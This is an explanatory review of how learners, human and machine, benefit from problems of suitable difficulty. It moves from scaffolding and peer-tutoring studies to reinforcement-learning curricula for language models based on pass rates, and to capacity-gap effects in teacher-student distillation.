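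This conditional result is weak. Its p-value was 0.04, and three closely related analyses (the same test without the adjustment, and the other test with and without it) gave no significant results. The training had also nearly doubled the time that groups spent working alone, from about five minutes to more than nine, so the researchers analysed contingency and working time as separate quantities instead of simply comparing trained and untrained teachers. Teachers who differed in contingency may have differed in other ways too, and the measure came from only two conversations per teacher in each of two lessons. Still, the longer gaps between visits show a drawback of contingent teaching. With about 25 students in the room, a teacher who takes longer to diagnose one group's problem leaves the others waiting.

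Kurt VanLehn (2011), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared human and computer tutors across many earlier experiments. Human tutoring raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. Programs that responded to each step of a student's solution raised them by 0.76, and programs that responded only to the final answer raised them by 0.31. Tutoring on the reasoning behind each step brought no additional gain. So feedback on steps seems to help more than feedback on answers, but the benefit doesn't keep growing as the steps get smaller. The near tie with human tutors is also hard to reconcile with the view that tutoring works because of a person's moment-to-moment judgment, since the programs had much less of it.

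Brian Belland and colleagues (2017) looked more directly at whether adjusting help matters. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* combines 144 experiments in which software helped students with open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. Software that added or withdrew help over time did about as well as software that always gave the same help. Basing the changes on the student's performance rather than some other plan also made no measurable difference. The studies being compared differed in many other ways, so the comparison could miss a modest effect, but it agrees with Smit and colleagues that help can be useful without careful adjustment.

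### When help gets in the way

There is better evidence that students eventually need less help. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (2003), Slava Kalyuga and colleagues describe how materials helpful to beginners become useless or harmful to more advanced students. In one set of experiments, apprentices learned to program relay circuits either by studying worked examples or by solving problems. Beginners learned more from the examples, but after enough training they learned more from solving problems.

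The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner who tries to solve 3x + 5 = 20 without help has to search for a method while keeping track of the numbers, which may leave little attention for learning why the method works. Explaining each line of the solution removes the search. But a student who already knows the method has to read the explanation and match it to what they know, which leaves less attention for anything new. Van de Pol and colleagues describe a similar risk that students given too much help by a teacher will process the material superficially and not connect it to what they already know.

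This supports withdrawing help in the long run, which need not conflict with the results on contingent tutoring, because the experiments cover different timescales. The apprentices went from beginners to fairly competent programmers, whereas the tutors in the block experiment adjusted their help from one move to the next within a single session. A teacher could get the overall level of help right for a beginner and gain nothing by adjusting it every few seconds. Wood himself doubted that everyone needed constant adjustment. In his lecture, he says some children made extraordinary progress even with teaching that was far from contingent, and he expects contingency to matter mainly for struggling students.

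Teachers can also adjust the problem instead of the help, and a recent trial gives some of the clearest evidence that this works. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same AI chatbot for help. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem for the other half from four levels of difficulty. Students rarely solved a problem on their first attempt, so right and wrong answers alone would have made nearly everyone look like a beginner. The algorithm instead estimated each student's progress from the number of serious attempts and their conversations with the chatbot.

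Among the 770 students analyzed, those who received the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. This modest gain would move a median student to about the 56th percentile, and it required no extra teaching time. Since both groups had the same tutor, the difference came from the choice of problems. The algorithm picked whichever problems it predicted would lead to the highest performance, and the researchers attribute the gain mostly to students staying more engaged. The result therefore doesn't show that the best problems were only slightly too hard.

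### A slightly better peer or an expert?

In most of these studies, the helper is far ahead of the student. The tutor in the block experiments knew how to build the pyramid, could see immediately whether a move was right, and deliberately held back help. Scaffolding research is therefore mostly about teaching in small steps, and it provides little evidence about supervisors who are nearly equal to the learner. To study the effect of supervisor strength, researchers have to compare helpers of different ability.

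In *Bothered by Abstraction* (2001), Pamela Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had beginners and experts teach complete novices to wire an electronic circuit. Novices taught by beginners did better on that circuit. The experts' instructions were more abstract and left out concrete details that novices needed. But novices taught by experts did better on a different task in the same field, presumably because the abstract explanations carried over. Which teachers were better therefore depended on the task, and a test on only the first task would have missed the experts' advantage.

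Dale Schunk's experiments are often cited in favour of learning from peers. In *Peer Models* (1985), Schunk and Antoinette Hanson showed videos of subtraction to children who had trouble with it. Children who watched another child learn became more confident and scored higher than those who watched a teacher. It made no significant difference whether the child in the video solved everything easily or struggled at first and gradually improved. But in *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors* (1987), Schunk, Hanson and Paula Cox found that children who had difficulty with fractions learned more from watching a single peer who struggled than a single peer who performed perfectly. Watching several peers who performed perfectly worked about as well as watching one who struggled.

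The children judged themselves to be more like the models who struggled, and Schunk's explanation is that seeing a similar child succeed persuades them that they can too, which is an effect on motivation. The researchers scripted the videos, so the model's mistakes were deliberate and the videos always showed the correct method by the end. An expert who acted out the same struggle convincingly might have done just as well. The results support showing students how someone overcomes a difficulty, but they don't show that a less capable teacher has better knowledge to pass on.

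Students can learn from peer tutors. *Educational Outcomes of Tutoring* (Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik, 1982) found that school tutoring programmes, most of which used other students as tutors, raised test scores by about 0.40 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan, 2020), a review of 96 randomized trials, compared types of tutor. Programmes using teachers or trained teaching assistants had larger effects on average than those using volunteers or parents. The programmes also differed in training, schedules and supervision, so tutors' knowledge may not explain the difference.

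Tutors don't need to be expert teachers, though. In two Chicago trials described by the American Institute for Boys and Men, tutors without full teaching qualifications worked with pairs of high-school students for 50 minutes every school day. Mathematics scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the first and 0.40 in the second. But an adult who can tutor high-school mathematics is still well ahead of a student who is failing it, so these trials don't test a small lead either.

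The best evidence on tutors who are barely ahead comes from children. In his lecture, Wood describes pairs of six-year-olds in which one child had recently learned to "count on", which means taking a ten-pence coin as ten and continuing with eleven, twelve and so on. The other child still counted the coin as one. The pairs had to agree on whether they had enough money to buy something. When one boy counted the coin as one, his partner picked it up, said it was ten, and slowly counted the pennies after it. The boy then copied her, and the next day he could do a range of similar tasks alone.

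Wood had picked children who were about to make this discovery anyway, and he says most of the others were much worse helpers. Some children knew perfectly well how to do the task but seemed unable to help their partners at all, so knowing slightly more than the other child was not enough. The girl stood out because she noticed what her partner had missed, got him started and then let him continue. An adult who knew much more could do the same.

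The girl was also right, and her partner accepted her answer. Jonathan Tudge's *Processes and Consequences of Peer Collaboration* (1992) studied pairs who had no reliable way to settle who was right. Tudge showed 162 children aged five to nine a balance beam with weights on it and asked which way it would tip. Some worked alone, and others worked with a partner who was less, equally or more competent. Each pair had to agree on a prediction but never saw which way the beam tipped. Some children improved and others got worse, and both changes persisted when Tudge tested them again later.

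Confidence may explain part of the decline. Suppose the left side of the beam has three weights at distance 2 and the right side has two weights at distance 4. The right side goes down, since 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2. A child who only counts weights will confidently say that the left side goes down. A more advanced child knows that distance matters too, but may not know how to combine it with weight and so may be unsure of the answer. If the confident child wins the argument, the more advanced child may give up the better approach. In a later experiment, Tudge and colleagues let some children see what the beam did, and they improved more than children who had to rely on discussion.

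## Do models learn fastest from problems they can solve about half the time?

Several groups have concluded that the most useful training problems are those the model solves about half the time, but the answer depends a lot on the training method. Researchers can test this more directly with models than teachers can with students, because they can measure a model's pass rate and train identical copies of it on different problems.

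### Easy problems first

Curriculum learning, or sorting training examples by difficulty, is older than large language models. In the 2009 paper that named the approach, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The network did best on new shapes when it spent the first half of its training on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles.

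Later results were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur trained image classifiers on examples in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and random order. On standard datasets, random order did about as well as the other two. Starting with easy examples helped only when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, suspected that part of the trouble was that researchers often measured difficulty in ways that had little to do with the model being trained. They ranked a series of models from weakest to strongest and looked for "transitional" problems, which every model below a certain level fails and every model at or above it solves. In one experiment, they saved versions of a small language model as training raised its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic from 35% to 59%, and used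 six of them to sort the problems into levels. They then trained fresh copies of the original model.

Copies that worked up from the easiest level did best, followed by copies that got the transitional problems in random order, and then copies that started with the hardest level. Inamdar and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they built the series by adding more and more worked examples to one model's prompt. The training budgets were modest, and Wu and colleagues had also found that order mattered when training was short. The results support starting just beyond what the model can do, but they don't identify a best pass rate, because each model is counted only as solving or failing a transitional problem.

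### Where one half and 85% come from

The case for one half comes from pass-or-fail reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average reward is p, and the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half.

Variance matters because many methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem. The most common is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each attempt in a group, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing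 from the problem.

The chance that eight attempts at a problem all get the same reward is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 50%, that is 2/256, or 0.8%. At 5%, all eight fail about 66% of the time, so two-thirds of the groups waste computation. The same is true at 95%, because all eight usually succeed. More attempts make hard problems more usable. At a 5% pass rate, 16 attempts all fail 44% of the time, and 128 attempts all fail about once in 700 groups.

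The pass rate doesn't need to be exactly one half, because the variance changes fairly little near its peak. At 30% or 70%, the variance is still 84% of the maximum.

The "85% rule" comes from a different calculation, which Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2019. Their learner chooses between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let Δ be the strength of the evidence for the right answer, and suppose the learner's perception adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The learner makes a mistake when the noise outweighs the evidence, which happens with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

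Learning makes perception more precise. If k = 1/σ is the precision, the error rate is Φ(−kΔ), and a small increase in k lowers it in proportion to

Δ × φ(kΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. On very hard problems Δ is close to zero, so extra precision has almost no evidence to work with. On very easy ones φ(kΔ) is close to zero, because the learner hardly ever makes a mistake that extra precision could fix. The product is largest when kΔ = 1, and the error rate is then Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The learner is right about 84% of the time, which rounds to 85%. The figure depends on the shape of the noise. With Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve, the same calculation gives an error rate of 18.4%.

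The two calculations disagree mostly because a 50% success rate means something different in each. With two options, guessing is right half the time, so a learner at 50% has found no usable evidence. On an open-ended maths problem, guesses are almost never right, so a model with a 50% pass rate has a method that works some of the time. Feedback is also more informative with two options, because learning that one is wrong reveals the right answer, while a failed maths attempt rules out only one of many possible answers.

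Reward variance can be high even when a model is only guessing. A model that picks at random from four options has a pass rate of 25%, which gives it three-quarters of the maximum reward variance. Yet its correct attempts contain no better reasoning than its wrong ones.

Neither calculation directly predicts how fast a language model will learn. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show in *Goldilocks RL* that the average GRPO update from a problem is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). This is only an upper limit, so a problem with a 50% pass rate could still produce a small update. They also describe their analysis as a simplified intuition.

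Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, instead consider how far the model is from the best model that training could produce. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. They argue that the KL divergence between the starting model and the best one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which again peaks at one half. However, this is only a good approximation when the penalty is strong. Their exact formula for the divergence is

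ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

For p = 0.9 and β = 1, this comes to 0.035, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.045. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the divergence is largest at a pass rate of about 10%. So even under this theory, the problems the model can learn most from get harder as a weaker penalty lets training change the model more.

### What filtering by pass rate achieves

Bae and colleagues tested their idea on a 3-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. At each step, the model attempted every problem 16 times. The researchers discarded any problem whose pass rate was outside a chosen range and drew new ones until the batch was full. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 20.2 before reinforcement learning.

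| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3 |
| 10% to 90% | 28.4 |
| 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9 |
| Above 40% (hard problems removed) | 23.8 |
| Below 60% (easy problems removed) | 25.8 |

Keeping pass rates between 30% and 70% also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 39.6 to 41.8. The three narrowest ranges did about equally well, which fits the flat-topped curve.

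Small differences in the table may be due to chance. One of the benchmarks appears to have only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer on it would raise the overall average by about 0.7. Oddly, the average fell to 24.9 when training left out only the problems that the model failed every time, even though GRPO learns nothing about correctness from those problems. The steady improvement as the range narrows from both sides is better evidence than any single comparison.

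Filtering to the 40–60% range let the model pass the best result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many updates. However, the model also had to attempt and discard many more problems to fill each batch, which could make the whole run longer. Rating the problems once before training avoids these extra attempts, but it raised the average only to between 26.3 and 28.4, probably because the ratings go out of date as the model improves.

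Mahrooghi and colleagues tried to get the benefit without the wasted attempts. They trained a second, smaller model to read a problem and predict the standard deviation of the learner's rewards. For each training example, the system drew a random set of candidates and usually chose the one with the highest prediction. They tested this on five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using a collection of more than 3 million maths problems. Accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the models matched ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer updates. Both methods had eight processors, and the selecting model used one of them, so the comparison was fair on hardware.

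An older method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, also aims for problems of intermediate difficulty, but it predicts the pass rate directly. In the same experiments, it did worse than random selection on four of the five models. Evidently, a method that targets these problems also needs a reliable way to identify them.

The benefit may also shrink when training already revisits hard problems. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with repeated practice on stored problems that the model had failed more than half the time. Adding the Goldilocks method improved average scores by only 0.1 to 0.5 points.

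### Bringing hard problems within reach

Filtering discards problems the model can't yet solve, and these may be the ones its developers care about most. Another option is to make these problems easier for a while.

Suppose a solution has four steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. Its pass rate is about 6%. Supplying the first two steps raises the pass rate to 25%, and supplying the first three raises it to 50%. Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), a method by Qu and colleagues, gives the model the opening of a worked solution and has it continue. This practice can also help the model solve the whole problem unaided. If it learns to get each of the last two steps right 90% of the time, its unaided pass rate rises from 6% to 20%, and the chance that eight attempts all fail drops from 60% to 16%. It can then learn from the problem without being given any steps.

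In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) changed the form of the question instead. They collected problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 64 attempts, and rewrote each as multiple choice with four options, multiple choice with ten options, and a fill-in-the-blank question that reveals part of the answer. If the answer is 101, the model might see a 1 followed by two blanks. Each problem starts in the four-option form and moves to the next form once the model gets at least half its attempts right, until the problem is back in its original form.

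With this training, the Qwen model went from solving none of the original problems to solving 10.1%, and a Llama model reached 8.6%. With ordinary GRPO on the original problems, Qwen reached 6.4% and Llama solved none. GRPO shouldn't have helped Qwen if every attempt failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that either a few lucky successes had a large effect, or Qwen improved because Qwen models are known to improve even with random rewards.

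The paper counts the other five benchmarks, but not this one, as held out from training, so the gains on the original problems may partly reflect remembered answers. But the average across all six benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 40.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 17.7% for Llama, which is good evidence that the models learned something more general.

The experiments also show the problem with guessing. Before any training, Qwen scored 33.8% on the four-option questions, not far above the 25% expected by chance. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned models on correct solutions to only one form of question. Models trained on four-option questions, the easiest form to get right, scored lowest on the original questions, at 11.1%, compared with 15.5% for ten options and 18.9% for fill-in-the-blank.

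Lee and colleagues used a larger model to help small ones answer questions about images. When a small model failed more than half its attempts at a question, they gave it the question again with two solutions attached: a correct one from the larger model and a wrong one of its own. The solutions were unlabeled and in random order, so the small model had to work out which was correct. Another version of the prompt included only the small model's wrong answers and stated that they were all wrong.

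They tracked the questions that a 2-billion-parameter model had initially failed every time and later practised again. With the extra prompts, the model learned to solve 28% of them without help in at least half its attempts, compared with 4% with repeated practice alone.

The same researchers varied the help given in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the correct solution, the model started out right 88% of the time, but another AI model judged that it had copied 87% of its answers, and it ended up worse than with practice alone. When the prompt contained a correct and a wrong solution, the model started out right only 23% of the time and copied much less, and this version worked best. When the prompt contained only the two final answers, the model started out right 45% of the time, the closest of these three to one half, but learned no more than from practice alone. A pass rate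 near one half therefore doesn't make a problem useful if the model can reach the answer without learning how to solve it.

The evidence on giving models partial solutions is mixed. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that POPE beat ordinary GRPO on maths problems that their model almost never solved. Lee and colleagues tested several related methods, though not POPE itself. They found that on image questions, giving the model the opening of a solution worked about as well as repeated practice, but on text and video it worked less well.

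### Objectives that favour harder problems

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, so raising a problem's pass rate from 1% to 2% counts the same as raising another's from 50% to 51%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) instead proposes maximizing the average logarithm of the pass rate, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. Its method, MaxRL, changes one line of the usual code to divide by the group's average reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, GRPO weights that attempt at about 3.9 and MaxRL weights it at 15. If eight succeed, both methods give each success a weight of 1.

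A simplified calculation shows how this changes which difficulty is best. Suppose one number, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), controls the model's success on a problem. A small increase in the log-odds raises the pass rate p in proportion to p(1 − p). Each training objective multiplies this by its own weight, which is 1 for the average pass rate, 1/√(p(1 − p)) for GRPO, 1/p for the logarithm, and (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)/p for MaxRL, where T is one less than the number of attempts. The table gives the resulting push on the log-odds, scaled to equal 1 at a pass rate of 50%.

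| Objective | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate, weighted again by p(1 − p) | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Average pass rate | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.19 |
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.44 |
| MaxRL with 16 attempts | 0.28 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average logarithm of the pass rate | 1.98 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

A pass rate of one half is best for the first three objectives. For MaxRL, the best pass rate in this model is about 26% with eight attempts, 17% with 16, and 4% with 128. The most useful problems therefore get harder as the number of attempts increases, but they can't be impossible, because MaxRL also provides no learning signal when every attempt fails.

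In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, MaxRL usually did better than GRPO. A small model trained to find its way through mazes solved 84% of new mazes on the first attempt with MaxRL and 40% with GRPO. The difference was smaller for a language model trained on grade-school word problems, at 33% and 29%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the MaxRL model solved 83% of them at least once, and the GRPO model only 49%. With GRPO, the model seems to have become reliable on some problems but lost the ability to solve others even occasionally.

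On those word problems, GRPO reached its best first-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30. A developer with a small budget might therefore still prefer an objective that favours problems the model solves about half the time.

Tajwar and colleagues also compared MaxRL with ordinary reinforcement learning that weights each problem by p(1 − p), as in the table's first row. MaxRL did better in every setting. After training on a large set of maths problems, the model with p(1 − p) weighting needed 12.6 to 29 times as many attempts as the MaxRL model to solve the same share of test problems at least once. In an image-classification test where the model's initial pass rate was about 0.1%, training with p(1 − p) weighting barely improved the model, while MaxRL with at least 1,024 attempts per image did about as well as training on the correct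 labels.

The researchers meant this weighting to represent the approach of Bae and colleagues, who instead replace an unsuitable problem with a better one, so the batch stays full of useful comparisons. The weighting keeps the unsuitable problem but gives it almost no weight. It also discounts hard problems twice, since the average pass rate already favours problems of middling difficulty. The experiments show that p(1 − p) weighting is a poor choice, but not that MaxRL would beat a filter that keeps pass rates between 30% and 70%.

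Some problems have low pass rates because they are faulty, so favouring hard problems risks favouring faulty ones. Chen and colleagues started with 8,922 problems, each of which Qwen had failed 64 times. Many were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had the wrong answer recorded. They kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's usual answer matched the recorded one. Some of the rest were probably sound but too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, the Llama model scored 32.2% on a standard maths test after training on the 958, compared with 24.2% after training on all 8,922. If a problem's recorded answer is wrong, a method like MaxRL would give a large weight to the rare attempt that makes the same mistake.

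### Learning when nearly every attempt fails

All these methods reward an attempt only for its final answer, so a model that completes 15 steps of a 16-step problem gets the same reward as one that fails immediately. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the whole problem has a pass rate of about 3%, and there is an 80% chance that all of eight attempts fail. Even then, the attempts differ a lot in how many steps they complete, so they could be compared on that.

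Fu and colleagues use those differences in a method called progressive point matching. It lists the intermediate results in one worked solution, such as the lemmas in a hard proof. Another model reads each section of the learner's attempt, counts how many of the listed results the learner has reached so far, and rewards the section for any increase. An attempt that reaches the final answer gets full credit even if it skipped some of the listed results. Otherwise, the learner could get more reward by collecting intermediate results than by finding a shorter route to the answer.

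They tested the method on artificial word problems of increasing length. The table gives the success rates of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after equal amounts of training.

| Feedback | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Credit for each section | 65% | 42% | 19% |

On the shortest problems, rewarding only the final answer worked slightly better than giving credit for each section. On the 16-step problems, rewarding only the final answer barely improved the model, whereas credit for each section raised success to 42%. A model can sometimes get the individual steps right even when the whole problem is nearly impossible for it, and with credit for each section, the difficulty of the steps is what matters.

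In another test, Fu and colleagues used maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts. They trained one copy with a limit of 4,000 tokens per attempt and another with 8,000. The 4,000-token limit was initially too short for the model to solve any of the problems, but the copy trained with it did better when both were given 16,000 tokens. The other copy had learned to guess early and stop. Both did better than a model trained with POPE.

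The gains were smaller on a more ordinary set of maths problems. First-attempt accuracy on test problems from the same collection was 45.9%, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. The method did better than GRPO on one of two competition benchmarks (37.9% against 35.4%) and worse on the other (53.5% against 56.0%). It also needs a worked solution for every problem and a model that can reliably recognize the same intermediate result in different words. It therefore suits problems that are too hard for the learner but that someone else has already solved.

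## Does a stronger teacher model produce a better student?

The worked solutions that help a model with hard problems often come from a larger model, and developers usually choose the strongest one they can get. Research on distillation calls the supervisor the teacher and the learner the student. A stronger teacher often produces a better student, but past some point, improving the teacher further can make the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It has several possible causes, some of which have little to do with the teacher's strength, so it is not clear evidence for keeping the supervisor only slightly ahead.

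### Intermediate teachers and a proposed ratio

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues studied the capacity gap in small neural networks in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019). *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023) describes their experiment, in which a two-layer student learned from teachers with four to ten layers. Adding layers to the teacher didn't always help the student. The researchers got better results by adding a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, which learned from the large teacher and then taught the student. An assistant is usually less accurate than its teacher, but the student can match its outputs more closely, and in these experiments the closer match mattered more than the lower accuracy. Assistants of every intermediate size helped. An assistant that had learned from the large teacher also did better than one trained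 directly on the data, so the large teacher still contributed something.

The best teacher may also change during training. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a teacher that suits a beginner can become inadequate as the student improves, which is a reason to use several teachers, from weakest to strongest. Developers can get intermediate teachers by saving versions of the final teacher during its own training, cutting a large teacher down to several sizes, or using smaller models from the same family.

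Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed a rule for picking a teacher without trying them all. For each student size, they compared teachers of several sizes and found that the best one had about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. The relationship between student size and best teacher size was almost perfectly linear (R² = 0.996).

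The models all had fewer than 3 billion parameters. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues created each student by deleting parts of its teacher and then distilling from the teacher into what was left. Making a 400-million-parameter student would require deleting 60% of a 1-billion-parameter teacher, but 86% of a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher's student therefore starts out more damaged, which could make it worse even if the larger teacher's guidance is just as good. The same problem applies to their larger test, in which a 3-billion-parameter student scored 28.5% on MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 26.8% with a 13-billion-parameter one. MMLU is a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%.

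### Where the student's loss turns upward

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, avoided this problem by training students separately from their teachers. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The researchers measured each model's loss (lower is better), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

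As the teacher's loss fell, the student's loss fell too, then levelled off and eventually rose. The researchers fitted a formula that splits the student's loss into two parts:

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The rest of the formula is how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. This shortfall gets smaller with more student parameters (N) and more training tokens (D), while g gets larger as the teacher improves. Suppose that three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and that the student's shortfalls are 0.10, 0.22 and 0.47. The student's losses are then 2.70, 2.62 and 2.67, so the middle teacher is best. (These numbers are invented.)

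The KL divergence between teacher and student grew in every case as the teacher improved, which supports the explanation that the student can no longer model the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues define capacity as the ability to learn, which includes both what a network can represent and how well training can find it. Size is only one part of capacity. Teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. The linear rule that Zhang and colleagues found is a special case that appears when every teacher trains on the most efficient amount of data for its size.

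Limited compute is another reason to use a teacher only slightly larger than the student. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train and run the teacher, the best teacher size levelled off just above the student's size. Running a larger teacher over all the student's training text took too much compute, and training a smaller teacher for longer was more efficient. This reason for a small gap would not apply if the teacher's compute didn't count towards the budget.

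A teacher's loss only partly predicts its usefulness, though. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers of four sizes on different amounts of text. Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which also learned from the actual text in whatever proportion worked best. The table gives the percentage improvement in the student's scores, averaged over 15 benchmarks, compared with training without a teacher.

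| Teacher's training text | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 80 billion tokens | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 300 billion tokens | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

With 300 billion tokens of training, the teacher the same size as the student was the most useful, even though the larger teachers were better models. The 8-billion-parameter teacher became less useful with further training. The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement well on new text similar to the training data, as Busbridge and colleagues would expect, but not on benchmarks or other kinds of text.

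These differences are small. The student's average score without a teacher was about 40%, so the 8-billion-parameter teacher's decline from 4.3% to 2.8% amounts to roughly 0.6 points, and its results at the training lengths in between go up and down. Every teacher in the table also helped, including some weaker than the student, so a developer who picked the strongest teacher would have lost only part of the benefit.

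The best teacher also depended on the student. When all the models trained on 50 billion tokens, a 0.7-billion-parameter student did best on the benchmarks with the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher. Students with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters did best with the largest teacher available, so the experiment did not show whether a teacher can be too large for them.

### Learning from written solutions

Companies rarely reveal their best models' probabilities, so developers often fine-tune a student on a teacher's written reasoning instead. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that small models sometimes learned less from a large teacher, or from one that wrote very long solutions, than from a smaller or briefer one. This disadvantage was usually smaller for students specialized in mathematics than for general models. It was larger for base models,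 which have only learned to predict text, than for models already trained to follow instructions.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated some of these experiments and included the students' scores before distillation. Distillation had made most of the students worse at mathematics, so comparing teachers in this setting mostly shows which one does less damage. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of how a solution is written, but it removes the harder problems that only the stronger teacher can solve.

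For a more realistic test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were, on average, more than 30 points ahead of the students, and gave each student all of its teacher's correct solutions. In a comparison of teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those 11, the smallest students did better with the smaller teacher, which is consistent with a capacity gap. In a comparison of a teacher that wrote short solutions with one that wrote long ones, the results were consistent with a capacity gap on only two of ten tasks.

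But where one teacher was much better at the task than the other, its students were as good or better at every size. The stronger teacher had supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when both teachers supplied the same number. It helped mainly by solving more problems, and its individual solutions were not clearly better to learn from. The count of eight out of 11 is uncertain because the tests had only about 100 questions per task and the researchers ran most of them once.

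### Choosing the answer instead of the teacher

If a teacher's advantage comes from the number of problems it can solve, a developer could collect correct answers from many teachers and choose among them for each student. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*. They first compared nine teachers on only the training questions that all nine had answered correctly (4,951 of 7,500 in the competition dataset MATH, for example). Although all the training answers were correct, the more accurate teachers didn't consistently produce more accurate students.

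Their explanation is that correct answers differ in how much they require the student to change. They call this the learning cost and base it on the size of the gradient, which is the adjustment to the student's parameters that an answer calls for. Calculating the gradient for every candidate answer would be slow, so they estimate the cost from a single reading of the question and answer by the student:

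cost = (1 − λ) × d_A² × ‖μ_A‖² + λ × d_A × d_Q × (μ_A · μ_Q)

In this formula, d_A is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, so it is higher when the student assigns those tokens lower probability, and d_Q is the same for the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are averages of the student's internal representations of the answer's and question's tokens, with each representation scaled to length one. When the answer's tokens have similar representations, ‖μ_A‖² is large, and the adjustments they make to the student's parameters tend to add up instead of cancelling out. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. An answer therefore requires a larger change to the student if the student assigns it low probability and its tokens push the parameters in similar directions. The topological proof that there are infinitely many primes would probably require a larger change than the familiar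 proof, although both are correct.

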